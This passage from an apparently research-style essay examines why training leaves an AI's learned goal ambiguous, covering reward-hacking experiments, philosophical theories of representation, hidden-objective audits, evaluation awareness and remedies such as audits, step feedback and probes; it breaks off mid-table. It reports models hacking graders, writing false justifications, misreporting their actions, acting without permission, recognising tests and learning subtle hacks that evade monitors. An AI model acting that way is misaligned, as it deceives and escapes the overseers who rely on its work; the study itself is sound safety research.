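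| Setting | Model | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seeds 1 and 2 | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seeds 1 and 2 | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seeds 1 and 2 | 10.1%, 14.8% | 44%, 71% |

Changing only the random seed moved Olmo 7B's rate on Frame Colleague by 26 or 27 points. In the combined setting, GPT-OSS 120B hacked and became significantly less misaligned than its baseline. Olmo 7B also became more misaligned in a control run with the loopholes closed, so it's not clear how much of its high score came from hacking.

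Training Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B on synthetic documents about hacking made them more misaligned on unrelated tests. This happened before any reinforcement learning, so neither model had been rewarded for hacking. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic had found no such rise.

They also tried inoculation, training Olmo 7B with each of six instructions that ranged from forbidding hacks to asking for them. The model learned to hack under all six, and learned fastest when asked to. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, the highest rates came from runs with inoculation prompts, even though inoculation is meant to reduce misalignment. This is weak evidence, because there was only one run per prompt and a KL penalty may have kept misalignment low throughout.

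Wichers, Tan and their colleagues fine-tuned models on fixed responses, so their prompts could affect only what the models learned from those responses. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so a prompt that permits hacking also produces more hacks to reinforce.

### Whether pretraining supplies the intended concept

One optimistic view is that language models largely avoid this problem. A maze agent starts with random weights and has to form a concept of its goal from pixels, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about correct programs and honest answers. Further training may therefore only need to point it towards a concept it already has.

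Inoculation prompting offers some support for this. The Qwen model trained only on hard-coded answers got better at writing correct programs, though it can't have learned what a correct program is from those examples. Tan and colleagues also found that a prompt's meaning matters a great deal. A prompt describing the subtle errors in insecure code prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not.

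In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. What a model already knows can therefore change what it learns from the same examples.

But pretraining supplies the rival concepts too. Besides correct programs, the training text covers graders and ways to fool them, and the AISI runs suggest that adding more text about these can be enough to make a model start hacking. Prior knowledge can also lead to generalisations that designers would not expect. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became more misaligned in general. They think the model treated the examples as evidence of malice.

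The pessimistic view is that training will usually favor a simpler proxy over the intended property. This view needs a definition of "simpler". Description length doesn't work, because "red" and "cross" are equally short, yet some agents preferred one and some the other. In the mazes, the preference depended on how easily the network could learn each feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features take up most of the updates and leave little for the rest. They also mention research suggesting that much longer training might overcome the effect.

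If ease of learning decides which property a model learns, the two views are less opposed than they look. Pretraining makes many otherwise hard concepts easy to learn, so a language model could learn "correct program" as easily as "passes the tests". Proxies might still have one advantage, because working out what the grader will reward is useful in every training environment, whereas the skills for a particular task are useful in only a few. If that habit transfers well between environments, more varied training could strengthen it, even though variety is a standard remedy for ambiguous training. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at scale.

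The optimistic view is most plausible when the intended property and the proxy earn the same reward, because prior knowledge can then determine which one the model learns. It is much less plausible when the proxy earns more. In AISI's prompted runs, the models had the intended concept and were explicitly told not to hack. But the researchers had removed the easy problems, so honest attempts often failed where a hack would pass, and the models learned to hack.

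## What trained behaviour shows about what was learned

Suppose a tester finds that a coding agent has edited its grader's record so that a failed program counts as a pass. She might conclude that training rewarded edits like this, that the agent aims to get high scores, and that it will tamper with other records after deployment. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they need different evidence.

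### History, goal and forecast

What training rewarded is the easiest of these to check, if the developer kept records. According to The Decoder, the evaluation organisation METR wants outside investigators to be able to run classifiers over a model's training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred. It also recommends ablations, in which developers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. The count would help to show whether training rewarded the behaviour, and the ablation would help to show whether that reward affected the model. Investigators can't tell either from the behaviour alone. In the AISI replication, for example, some models became more misaligned after training on documents about reward hacking, before they had received any reward for it.

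An agent with a goal represents some outcome internally and chooses actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. It should therefore find another route when someone blocks the usual one, and drop an action that no longer works. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have been heading for the end of the level, or it may only have learned to run right and jump over things. Testing it on a level that ended on the left would help to show which it had learned.

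Researchers can predict an agent's behaviour without assuming that it has goals. Brown and Young predicted most of their maze agents' preferences from ten numbers per agent, whether or not the networks contained anything that corresponded to those numbers. Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict what it will do. A doctor who wants her patients to recover may give them a new drug or withhold it, depending on what she believes the drug does.

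### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer two things at once: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

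$$p(R) = \pi$$

Nothing in this set-up depends on the agent being human. For the coding agent that edits its grader's record, at least four kinds of pair fit:

| What the agent wants | How it turns this into actions |
|---|---|
| A high score | It plans competently |
| A low score | It always does what would be best if it wanted the opposite |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule, whatever its reward function |
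| To take exactly the action it does take in each situation | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

The second row follows from the first if we define the reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The third row works for any reward function, because a planner that ignores its input can produce any policy.

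Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the last three rows by preferring the simplest explanation, though those rows may seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the third and fourth rows consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the pair it reverses.

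The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because a reasonable account of what a person wants has to specify the size of each of her biases. In experiments, for example, the last digits of a person's social security number can affect how much she will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the reasonable pair is longer as a conjecture, and all their comparisons of length depend on using a reasonable programming language.

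Watching the person in more environments would help if she were perfectly rational, but it isn't enough here, because the observer already knows her entire policy. The practical danger arises when a machine acts on what it infers. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

For a trained system, the theorem limits claims about goals much more than forecasts. All four rows of the table produce the same policy, so the forecast of what the agent will do in that environment is the same for every row. The forecasts can differ once someone changes the agent. If a developer replaced the agent's planner with a better one, an agent whose goal was a high score would score higher, while the agent in the second row would start scoring low.

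People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Someone who watches a beginner lose at chess assumes that the beginner was trying to win. Observers of an AI system have less reason to trust such assumptions, but they can also use information about its training. If they know that training rewarded high scores, they have a reason to favour the first row over the second, although the agent's behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

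### Forecasts when the goal is known

In practice, nobody has seen an agent in every situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about what it will do in another, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their assumptions mostly favour the observer. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees the utility each decision produces. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer doesn't know what else the model contains.

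In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1. A good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The outcome depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, and on other, unrecorded traits. After training, the AI treats patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the training data equally well. The table gives the average outcome the AI would expect from each treatment under each model.

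| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed at level 1, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed at level 1, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI would choose treatment 1 if its decisions followed model A and treatment 0 if they followed model B. Even an observer who knows the AI's exact goals and has unlimited records of its past decisions can't predict which treatment it will choose.

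A short calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, in the AI's view, for the new patients. In training, 40% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1. Good outcomes in this group made up 0.4 of all cases under treatment 1 and 0.2 under treatment 0. The other 60% of patients had a different blood pressure, so the records don't show how they would respond at level 1. At one extreme, treatment 0 would help all of them and treatment 1 none of them, and at the other extreme the reverse. Hence

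$$(0.4 - 0.2) - 0.6 \;\leq\; \Delta \;\leq\; (0.4 - 0.2) + 0.6$$

so $\Delta$ lies between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes both positive and negative values, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. If over two thirds of the training patients had been at level 1 and had responded in the same way, the whole range would have been positive, and the observer could have been certain that the AI would choose treatment 1.

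Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a known intervention of this kind. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. If the agent learns only that something about its patients has changed, not how, the range runs from −1 to 1, and the observer cannot rule out any decision from any record of past behaviour.

They also consider an agent that has learned a proxy, which is closer to the situation of a designer who doesn't know what her reward taught. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that this notion agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good. The range for $\Delta$ widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows of no relation between the two, the range is again −1 to 1. A designer can therefore make some forecasts without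 knowing exactly which goal an agent has learned, but she needs to know something about how that goal relates to the one she can measure.

Some of an agent's beliefs are even harder to infer. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if the person affected would have fared equally well had she belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is consistent with an agent that believes its decisions are fair in this sense. An observer who has only the behaviour can never establish either that the agent intends to be unfair or that it comes close to being fair.

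These are worst-case results, so they allow for every causal model that fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce it. Brown and Young's maze agents had mostly consistent preferences, although no theorem guaranteed this. A developer can rely on such regularities to make a good guess, but to rule out a dangerous action she needs evidence that they will also hold in the new environment.

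### Flies, food or small dark things

Philosophers of mind have a much older example of the same difficulty. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. Where frogs evolved, these were usually flies, which are food. When the frog sees such an object, its visual system enters a state that triggers the tongue. Does this state represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving?

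The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes theories that answer such questions in terms of what a state is for. In the usual version, a trait's biological function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating a fly even when there is no fly, so these theories can explain how a representation can be wrong.

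Jerry Fodor objected that selection doesn't determine which function the frog's state has. Suppose that in the frog's environment all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection can't favour one over the other. The choice of description still matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has made a mistake if its state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

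A related problem remains even if one sometimes occurs without the other. The frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog's ancestors catch food, and so survive and reproduce. Each of these steps contributed to the detector's selection.

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of providing food. In the past it succeeded when the state coincided with food, so the state means "frog food". Critics reply that this makes the content too specific, since an infected fly or a nearby crow would also have prevented the benefit. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a different worry. These imaginary animals inherit a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in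 the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the animals' inner state represents the absence of snorf. But the kimu would eagerly join a group of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

On Karen Neander's theory, the kimu's state represents red, as most people would probably say. She looks at what the sensory system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain react to size, darkness and movement, but they can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The frog's state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing". Neander says it doesn't mean "a certain pattern of light on the retina" because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

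Fred Dretske focused mainly on this last problem, which closely resembles Cohen's choice between the box and the camera. Some bacteria contain magnets that guide them down towards oxygen-free sediment, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have been misled if their magnets indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if they indicate magnetic north. Dretske proposed that a state can definitely represent the more distant thing, here the sediment, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. If a creature could keep learning to find the sediment by light, taste and other signs, no fixed list of nearby signals would match everything that triggers the state, but the sediment would stay the same. Philosophers still dispute whether this works, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

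None of these answers has won general acceptance. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Millikan's theory can rule out patterns of light, because light doesn't feed anything, but can't single out one property of the prey, such as being small, nutritious or free of poison. *How Frogs See the World* proposes judging the theories by whether they fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and concludes that Millikan's fails this test in the frog's case.

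### How far the comparison holds for training

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several of these theories let functions come from learning as well as evolution, so a history of rewards could give a network's internal states functions of their own. But the theories then face the same problem with the network as with the frog. A coding agent earned its rewards because the grader recorded passes. The grader recorded passes because the tests passed, and the tests usually passed because the programs were correct. Each step helps to explain why training strengthened the agent's behaviour, just as each step from the dark speck to the frog's offspring helps to explain why evolution selected the frog's detector.

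The philosophers' question also differs from the one that developers usually ask. Millikan and Neander agree that the frog will snap at a pellet, but they disagree about whether this is a mistake. The standard teleological theories can give two systems different contents without predicting any difference in what they do. In one thought experiment, an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson, called Swampman, comes into existence by pure chance. On these theories, Swampman's brain states represent nothing because they have no history of selection, yet he behaves so much like Davidson that Davidson's friends can't tell the difference.

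These theories therefore give little direct help to a tester who wants to know whether an agent will edit another record. She may not need them to identify mistakes either. Unlike the frog's evolution, training has a designer, and a faulty program fails by the designer's standard whatever the agent's internal states represent.

Another difference favours the tester over the biologist. The frog can't tell a fly from a pellet that looks like one, so its behaviour can't show which it is after. A language model can often tell a correct program from one that merely passes its tests. If it can, its choices when the two conflict are evidence about which it pursues. Testers can also produce thousands of such conflicts in a day, while the frog's ancestral environment is gone. But they have to think of the right conflicts first and assume that the model behaves normally in an artificial test.

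### Whether a system that hacks its reward wants reward

A rewarded learner needn't have reward as its goal. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, compares reward in people with vision. Signals from the retina change a person's estimate of how far away a chair is, but the estimate is about the chair, not the retina. He suggests that biological reward signals likewise provide evidence about another quantity, which the mind tries to maximise. An agent built this way would gain nothing by forging its own reward, and the same is true of the agent in Everitt and colleagues' work that treats feedback as evidence. The learning can still go wrong, though. For example, if the quantity is healthy eating but the signal comes from sugar, the agent's estimates never become accurate.

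This theory is about people and doesn't explain how language models work, but it does show that a system can learn from reward without wanting it. Reward hacking looks like stronger evidence that a system wants reward, because a system that hacks has obtained a high score instead of doing the intended task.

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner argued that training usually won't produce agents that mainly pursue reward. People later told him that language models' frequent reward hacking had refuted him. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as a program that stores the expected outputs of its tests. The other is trying to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. He thought almost all the hacking that people had observed was of the first kind, while his essay was about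 the second.

A simple calculation with four hypothetical coding agents supports part of his reply. The first aims to write correct programs, the second to pass tests, and the third to get reward. The fourth has no general aim and has only picked up some tricks. If the first agent hard-codes expected outputs in 1% of hard problems and each of the others does so in 90%, then seeing an agent do this once multiplies the odds against its being the first by 90. The odds among the other three don't change, no matter how many times the agent does it.

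A tester can tell these agents apart only in cases where they would act differently. Turner proposes offering the system a choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward, which is the choice he uses to define a reward optimiser. He would count his prediction as refuted if a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by interfering with the reward signal. The system must not have been told or specially trained to maximise reward. The closest evidence he cites is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, the model did this in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

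A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of what it learned to value. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may value reward for itself or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from pretraining data about how AI systems think.

A low rate of tampering, however, is weak evidence about a model's goals if the model expected someone to notice or doubted that the edit would work. Cohen's argument predicts this restraint from a reward-seeker that can't yet protect itself. Turner's test is also narrow. An agent that does whatever its graders favour, on every kind of task, doesn't count as wanting reward as long as it leaves the reward signal alone. Yet it has much the same fault, for someone who relies on its work, as an agent that does want reward.

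The breadth of the hacking is also evidence of what the model learned. Separate tricks could plausibly explain a model that exploits one familiar flaw, but they are a much less plausible explanation for a model that keeps finding new flaws in unfamiliar graders. A general aim of getting high scores would explain all of this behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason not to rely on simplicity alone, but the two explanations also make different predictions. A model that has learned only separate tricks should do no better than chance at exploiting a flaw unlike any it has met.

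Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will pursue reward. One of his reasons is that models are trained on many descriptions of clever AI systems that chase reward, and may come to behave like them. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce such a system.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would learn separate habits or a general aim. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and left out the other five. The model also exploited those five, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. Separate habits wouldn't explain this, but an aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly would. The researchers had deliberately trained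 the model to have such an aim, so the result shows that a model can acquire one but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Four teams, who didn't know how the model had been trained, then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. One would expect this failure if many objectives fit the same answers. But a single failure doesn't prove that behaviour was insufficient to reveal the objective, and the teams also differed in skill and methods.

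Evidence about motives is much less clear outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. This makes it unlikely that they broke in out of interest in the actual task, but an agent could study a scorer because it wants a high score, because it wants to pass the evaluation for some further reason, or because training had rewarded similar investigations.

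## What further information could reveal the intended property

The argument from goal ambiguity assumes that the intended property and its rivals agree in every training case, that the learner receives only scores for finished work and takes them at face value, and that designers can judge the learner only by its behaviour. For each assumption, researchers have proposed remedies that drop it, usually by adding a new source of information. But the new source can be ambiguous in the same way, as a small change to the coding example shows.

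### Auditing the ten wrong rewards

In the original example, a coding agent submitted 1,000 programs, and ten faulty ones passed the tests. Suppose an auditor reads all 1,000, finds the ten and changes their rewards from 1 to 0. Correctness then matches every reward, while the test results match only 990. If the reward follows correctness exactly, the probability of these 1,000 rewards is 1. If it follows the tests with 1% error, the probability is $0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-25}$. An ideal Bayesian learner comparing these two explanations favours correctness by about $2 \times 10^{24}$ to 1, the same odds by which it favoured the tests before the audit.

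But the auditor decided which rewards to change, so the property "the auditor judged the program correct" also fits all 1,000 cases. The audit therefore provides no evidence for choosing between that property and correctness. Having a second auditor check the first would not solve this, because "both auditors judged the program correct" would then fit every case too.

Sometimes this regress does no harm. If the auditor is right about every program the agent could write, an agent that optimizes for her approval will write the same programs as one that optimizes for correctness. Formal proof comes close to this. Suppose the designer states in logic exactly what a sorting program must do, and the agent has to prove that its program does it. Unless the proof checker has a bug, it will accept a proof only if the program meets the specification. A better evaluator is enough here, as long as the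 specification matches what the designer meant. It is also often enough if the auditor's mistakes are rare and random, because the agent can't aim for them.

The regress is harmful when the agent can find or cause the auditor's mistakes. Suppose the auditor overlooks one kind of timing fault, which occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary programs. The agent can solve 40% of a set of hard tasks, but for any task it can write a program that looks right and has this fault. An agent that aims for correctness will admit failure on the other 60%, whereas one that aims for approval will submit faulty programs for them. The auditor will accept all of these programs, so her error rate will rise from 0.01% to 60% even though her skill hasn't changed.

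More auditors help only if they make different mistakes. Two auditors who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spots.

### Cases that separate the rivals

The most direct remedy is to add training cases in which the intended property and the alternatives the designer can think of would earn different rewards. For a coding agent, she could include a wrong test and reward the program that follows the task description instead of passing the test. She could also set impossible tasks and reward the agent for admitting that it can't do them.

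An ideal learner would need very few cases that distinguish the intended property from the wrong one. If the verdict on each case is right 99% of the time, each multiplies the odds in favor of the intended property by 99, so three would offset an initial preference of nearly a million to one for the wrong property. Networks are not ideal learners, but they can also respond to a small number of these cases. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in about 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often.

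The main objection is that a designer can distinguish the intended property only from rivals she has thought of, and only in cases where she knows the right answer. The auditor's blind spots are the cases where she doesn't know it, which is why, in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, flawless training labels don't rule out an evaluation simulator.

She can partly get around this by planting faults. She takes a sound program, inserts a timing fault that the auditor would miss, and labels the program faulty. Because the label is based on her knowledge of what she inserted, not on anyone's inspection, the rewards now distinguish correct programs from those the auditor would accept. Planted faults may not resemble the ones a capable agent would write, but they extend the signal beyond what the auditor can see.

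Another weakness of artificial cases is that they may look artificial. A model could then learn the rule "follow the description if this looks like a test, and otherwise do whatever passes", which fits both the planted cases and the ordinary ones. This rival rule has become more plausible as models have become better at recognising tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures leave out any suspicion that the models didn't write down. They also concern testing rather than training, so they show only that models could often apply such a rule, not that they learn it.

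Designers could reduce the problem by basing the separating cases on records of real work. OpenAI has also recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set thresholds at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

### Feedback on steps

A grader that checks only results gives every correct result the same reward, however it was reached. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the outputs that receive the same score an equivalence class, and point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can belong to the same class. Feedback on individual steps divides these classes. For example, a coding agent that copied the expected outputs from the test file would lose credit for doing so, even though its program passed.

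In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers as feedback on reasoning steps, and needed fewer labels. To get sound reasoning, however, they needed either labels on steps or a reward model that imitated such labels. Among solutions with the right final answer, they cut the share that contained a reasoning error to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

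Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to harder problems, then had reward models choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem. A reward model trained on step labels chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. Labeling steps can therefore improve final answers as well as reasoning.

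One objection to grading steps is that a step can look sound when it isn't, and the steps a language model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. Exame describes 2025 experiments in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them, which a grader who gave credit for convincing steps would also have rewarded.

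Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since questioned how strongly an unmentioned hint indicates an unfaithful explanation, because a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations were faithful by other measures. This is a fair criticism of the 25% and 39% figures, but it doesn't apply to the invented justifications.

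Reading a model's reasoning can even make an evaluator worse at finding violations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the earlier model's full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the increase or published the number of records, so the figures may not generalise. AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

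Feedback on steps is most reliable when the steps are part of the work. A proof consists of its steps, so if each one follows from the last, the theorem holds however the model came up with it. A coding agent's commands and file edits are also part of its work, and a log can record their effects. The agent's written thoughts have no such fixed connection to the outcome, so feedback on them is less reliable.

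### Written purposes

Designers can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses according to a list of written principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason through its safety specifications before answering, so that they wouldn't have to infer the standards from labelled examples.

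A text that only the evaluator reads leaves the ambiguity in place, because the policy still receives only scores, and these fit "the evaluator thinks this follows the constitution" as well as "this follows the constitution". A policy that trains on the text itself gets information that the scores don't contain. For example, a coding agent's specification might include the instruction "If a test contradicts the description, follow the description and report the test." This favours correctness over passing the tests, even if no training case separates the two.

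Describing the intended property in words works only if the learner already connects those words with the right property, which pretraining may have taught it to do. Inoculation prompting provides some evidence for this, since rewording the training prompt can change what a model learns from identical responses.

But a written standard doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In AISI's experiments with open models, the models learned to hack their graders although the prompt prohibited it, because hacking was rewarded more. OpenAI's published Model Spec requires its models to be honest with users, but OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model wasn't always honest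 about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. These results don't show whether the model misunderstood the written standard or whether other parts of its training rewarded something else.

Defenders of written purposes can reply that this is a reason to correct the rewards rather than abandon the text. A sentence in the specification may decide between properties that earn the same reward, but if the wrong property earns more, every update works against that sentence. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that people and AI agents review training data to avoid reinforcing hacks, but that review has the same limits as the auditor's.

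### Treating the reward as evidence about its designer

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent takes its reward function literally, even in situations its designer never considered. Inverse reward design makes the agent treat the function as a choice its designer made for a reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose designer wants it to reach a pot of gold and keep to dirt paths where possible. She forgets to give lava a value because there is no lava where she tests the robot. A robot that takes the reward literally will later walk through lava as if it were harmless. With inverse reward design, the robot can instead infer that her reward function contains no information about lava, and go around it.

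The inference works by Bayes' rule. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward function that the designer wrote and $r^*$ the one that represents what she wants. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^* \mid \text{an agent pursues } \tilde r \text{ in training}\,]\big)$$

where $\beta$ is larger the more reliably she chooses good proxies. In words, she is likely to write a reward function if pursuing it in the training environment gives her what she wants. Since there was no lava in training, its true value makes no difference to the right-hand side. The agent's beliefs about lava therefore stay as they were before it saw the reward function.

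Uncertainty about what the designer wants isn't enough to keep an agent safe. In the coding example, suppose the designer rewards recorded passes in a sealed environment where the agent can't edit the record. Her choice makes equal sense whether she wants correct programs or just recorded passes. The agent then moves to a system where it can edit the record. Say an honest attempt is worth 0.4 either way, while an edit is worth 1 if she wants recorded passes and −1 if she wants correct programs. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants recorded passes, the expected value of an edit is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so it edits the record. An agent that judges each option by its worst plausible value would compare −1 with 0.4 and make the honest attempt.

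Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with planning that avoids states whose reward is uncertain. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, in their experiments, the method reduced reward hacking and made the agent risk-averse in new situations. The experiments used small simulated worlds, so they are not evidence that the method would work for language models.

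This kind of caution has a drawback, because many new situations are harmless or even better than the old ones. The survey describes a partial solution in which the system asks its user about the states it is least certain of.

A more serious objection is to the method's assumption, described in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that the designer chose her reward function because it led to behaviour with high true utility in training. A designer who can't see timing faults will choose a reward function that leads to programs that look good to her. If the agent assumes that her choice reflects the programs' true quality, it will conclude that she doesn't mind timing faults. She could tell the agent that she overlooks some faults, but it would then be relying on her to describe her own limitations correctly, like Everitt and colleagues' agent that treats feedback as evidence.

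### Reading internal representations

Developers might judge a network by its internal representations as well as its behaviour. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. The designer of a coding agent could train a probe on the agent's activations for programs she knows to be correct or faulty, then use it on programs that nobody can check.

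If the auditor supplied the labels, the probe might pick up the network's representation of "the auditor would accept this". This is the choice between ARC's direct translator and its human simulator again. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid it by using no labels at all. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a probe whose two probabilities minimise

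$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to every statement. The training uses no labelled answers, so the probe can't copy a labeller's mistakes.

But other properties besides truth also have this pattern. For example, let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be 1 when the auditor would accept "yes" and 0 when she would accept "no", and let $p_{\text{no}}$ be the reverse. The loss is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy the condition in this way. In their experiments, the method sometimes found a different prominent feature, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt.

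Looking inside the network narrows the candidate properties to those that the network represents in a readable form. Researchers can also alter a representation to see what changes. Suppose they suppress the activity that seems to represent "the grader will accept this", and the agent stops hard-coding outputs but writes honest programs as well as before. If they are right about what the activity represents, this result would be evidence about what caused the hard-coding, which a record of rewards could not provide.

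Developers already use simpler versions for monitoring. OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token they produce and passes possible concerns to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Classifiers like these can flag suspicious activity without identifying the goal behind it.

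### Keeping checks out of training

If a designer adds the output of a good monitor or probe to the reward, that output can stop being independent evidence. A check is informative only if its result would probably have been different had the program been bad, and training on the check favours bad programs that pass it.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 programs, of which 900 contain no hack, 90 contain an overt hack and 10 contain a subtle one. It flags every overt hack, no subtle ones, and 1% of the programs without hacks. The developer penalises flagged programs, and the agent learns to replace every overt hack with a subtle one.

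| | Before the penalty | After training with it |
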